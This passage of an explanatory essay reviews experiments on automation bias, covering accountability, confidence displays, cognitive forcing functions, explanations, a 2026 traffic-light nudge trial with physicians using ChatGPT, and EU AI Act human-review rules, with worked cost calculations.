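Across all crews, the average was 3.25 commission errors out of 6, or 54%. If each member of a pair had been as vigilant as a person working alone, and their lapses had been independent, both would have missed the same error only about 29% of the time, and pairs would have averaged about 1.8 errors. The second person therefore did not act as an independent check.

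This is unsurprising because one student pressed all the buttons while the other also did multiplication problems, and both saw the same directive on the same screen at the same moment. A second reviewer who judged the case without seeing the aid's output or the first reviewer's decision might do better, but Skitka did not test this. Pilots who flew in pairs in a NASA simulation also showed automation bias, but the simulation included no solo pilots for comparison.

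### Making people answer for the result

In an experiment with 181 people, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than those who were not.

Critics object that accountability may have increased motivation in general, since people who expect to answer for their results will probably try harder at everything, including reading gauges that have no aid attached. To test this, researchers would need to hold some people without an aid accountable too. If their performance improved just as much, accountability would be raising effort rather than correcting automation bias. An employer might not care about the difference as long as people make fewer errors.

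Accountability did not help everyone. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on airline pilots, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots already answer to their airline and the regulator for every flight, so an experimenter can add little accountability. Recruiters and claims reviewers probably fall somewhere between pilots and the people it did help.

Deference also depends on what people are accountable for. If a claims office judges reviewers by how many files they close in a day, phoning the garage to check a claim counts against them. If they have to justify each decision afterwards, they may defer more, because a decision that matches the aid's label may be easier to defend than one that contradicts it.

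### Showing how sure the aid is

Warning reviewers that an aid is right 90% of the time gives them the same estimate of its accuracy for every case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that changed with the case. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about how confident the aid was.

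Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals are the most informative result. In Sarter's earlier icing experiment, most pilots who received wrong advice stalled, even though they could feel the aircraft moving in ways that contradicted it. Pilots who know the system is unsure have a reason to take that feeling seriously and change their response before the aircraft stalls.

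Such a display could spare the claims reviewer most of her calls. Her aid mislabels 10 of 100 claims, and a £10 call to the garage catches 80% of errors that would cost £500 each. If she knows only the overall error rate, each call prevents £40 in losses on average, so she should make all 100, spending £1,000 to catch 8 errors. Now suppose the aid marks 20 labels as uncertain, and these include 8 of the 10 errors. A call about one of these prevents £160 in losses on average, while a call about any other prevents only £10, which is what it costs. She can make just the 20 calls, spending £200 to catch 6.4 errors on average.

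All of this depends on the aid expressing uncertainty where it is likely to be wrong. If it expresses confidence in its mistakes, the display leads the user to check other claims and trust the mistaken ones.

### Making people think before they accept

In medicine, a "cognitive forcing function" is a device that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such devices on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested an answer with reasons, and it was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

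Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, and some of these also saw how confident the system was whenever it was uncertain. The forcing designs changed when the suggestion appeared:

- **Update:** participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if they clicked for it.
- **Wait:** a message said that the system was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

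| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI system | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the system's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers on questions where the AI was wrong. But people without AI got 49% of these questions right, so even the participants who had to think first did much worse than they could have alone.

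The three designs did not differ significantly, so a 30-second delay may work about as well as asking people to decide first. The confidence message made no significant difference either, which seems to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's findings. But their instructor pilots saw updated information throughout a flight they knew how to fly, while the online workers saw a single percentage beside an answer they could accept with a click.

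#### The right advice that people gave up

In the first row of the table, the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points on the questions where the system was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. People must therefore have done worse when the system was right, which was on three-quarters of the questions. A rough calculation from the rounded averages gives an accuracy on those questions of about 72% when the suggestion appeared at once and 67% with the forcing designs.

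If those rates held for more and less accurate systems, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the system was wrong more than about one time in five. With a system that was wrong one time in twenty, people would get about 69% right with an immediate suggestion and 65% with a forcing design. The calculation is sensitive to rounding, but it clearly shows that the better the aid, the more good advice people would reject because of a measure against over-reliance. A hospital or an employer might still use such a measure if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

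Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong, so a company that chooses its software by user satisfaction might pick the design that encourages the most over-reliance.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that the designs helped people more if they scored high on "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the system was wrong, high scorers improved from 2% to 11% at finding the best replacement, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But on the easier step of identifying the ingredient, both groups improved by a similar amount, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

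The participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, with a bonus for the top performers. The researchers recruited 260 people and excluded 49 who repeatedly chose ingredients that were not on the plate. People with so little at stake may need more forcing than doctors do, or may respond to it with less thought.

### When an explanation helps

Participants who saw the suggestions immediately also saw explanations of them, and they still followed 64% of the wrong suggestions. Explanations are a popular remedy because they seem to let people see where an aid's reasoning goes wrong, but this works only if people read them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that many people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation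 bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people decide strategically whether an explanation is worth the effort. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation, and how much money people could earn. The last study measured how much people valued different explanations by finding how much reward they would give up to avoid mental effort.

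This agrees with the rule for when checking pays. With a claims aid that is right 99% of the time, the £10 call to the garage is not worth making. If the aid labels a claim invalid and gives the reason that the policy expired on 3 March, the reviewer can look up the date for about £1 of her time, which is worthwhile if the check catches more than a fifth of the errors. If the aid instead lists the weights it gave to fifteen factors, she would have to redo the assessment to find a mistake, so she may as well ignore the list.

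An explanation therefore helps when a person can check it faster than she could do the task herself. This is easy for a maze, where she can trace the route with her finger, but harder for a hiring score. A recruiter can check a low score for "limited leadership experience" against the relevant part of the résumé, but she has nothing to compare it with if the explanation is based on reaction times in an online game.

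### Traffic lights for physicians

In 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the earlier trial in Pakistan, tested whether a display could protect physicians from a chatbot's mistakes. They describe the trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

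The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw a two-part "nudge", a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to give physicians realistic expectations. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and as a traffic light.

According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For instance, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 90%, 75% and 60% would average 75% and turn the light red.

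Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. In the 2025 trial, wrong advice in half the cases lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points after adjustment, so a gain of 7.6 points would recover roughly half of the loss. The comparison is loose because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants. The interval also includes gains too small to matter.

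#### Right and wrong advice in the same score

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it combines the benefit of catching wrong advice with any effect on correct advice. If the nudge had no effect on the three cases with correct recommendations, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. If orange lights made physicians doubt correct recommendations and lose 5 points on those cases, the gain on the cases with wrong recommendations was about 20. If green lights reassured them about correct recommendations and added 5 points, the gain on the cases with wrong recommendations was only about 10.

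The difference matters for a hospital, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong. A nudge that raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 when it was right would improve the average only if ChatGPT were wrong in more than one case in five, the same threshold as in the meal experiment. The trial's registry entry lists comparing results by light colour as a secondary aim, which would help separate these possibilities.

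#### A second aid that checks the first

The traffic light is also a decision aid, and physicians can over-rely on it. A physician who stops reading carefully whenever the light is green is deferring to three language models instead of one. According to the registry entry, the standard safety warnings stay on the screen even when the light is green, but in Skitka's study a "Verify" reminder also stayed on the screen and people still over-relied on the aid.

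The light's usefulness also depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. The researchers invented the errors in the trial, so the three models that rated them had no particular tendency to make the same ones. The models may be more likely to share ChatGPT's own errors, because one of them was GPT-5.1 and the others, though from different companies, may have learned from much of the same text. In ordinary use, they might agree with a mistake that they would have caught if a researcher had planted it. A trial could test this by using ChatGPT's own errors instead of invented ones.

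The two parts of the nudge always appeared together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure had any effect. Skitka's results and the 43% of AutoCAMS students who accepted a wrong diagnosis after a clear warning suggest that general information reduces deference less than a signal about the specific case, but this is an inference from other tasks.

### Human review as a legal safeguard

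Lawmakers also try to protect people from wrong automated decisions by requiring a human reviewer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, evaluating and dismissing workers, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

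These duties are not yet in force for most such systems. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them, and those for employment systems now begin on 2 December 2027. In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone.

Rules like these assume that a reviewer who knows about automation bias will resist it. Skitka's study partly supports this, since students who learned about the errors made about a third fewer commission errors. But the same lesson did not reduce omission errors, which at work might include missing a discriminatory pattern that no alert flags. The pilots' results give the assumption no support.

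People need to be able to override the system, but the trials show that this ability achieves little alone. The participants in the meal experiment, the AutoCAMS students and the physicians could all reject the advice, yet many of them followed it when it was wrong. A company could satisfy a rule that only requires a person to approve each dismissal by having a manager click through a list. If the system wrongly selected 10 of 100 employees and she approved them all, those 10 would lose their jobs, just as they would have without her review.

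The AI Act is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's results with pairs suggest that verifying separately is important, because a second person watching the same screen as the first did not help.

Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the system, and time to use it. Human review has a better chance of working for dismissals than for hiring, because the supervisor often knows the employee's work and the employee can object. A recruiter with 2,404 applications has neither advantage, and even a 30-second pause before each score would add 20 hours to her work. Unless her employer gives her extra time, she will have less time to read the files.

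Employers may also struggle to prove that a review was real. More than half of the AutoCAMS students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it, so a log of opened files would not convince a careful regulator. An employer could get better evidence by mixing past cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue, including some where the system was wrong, and counting how many errors she catches and how many correct recommendations she rejects. This would also let her see the system fail, which made the AutoCAMS students check more. She might then start rejecting good recommendations too, as people did after seeing a forecasting model err, but her count of wrongly rejected recommendations would show this.
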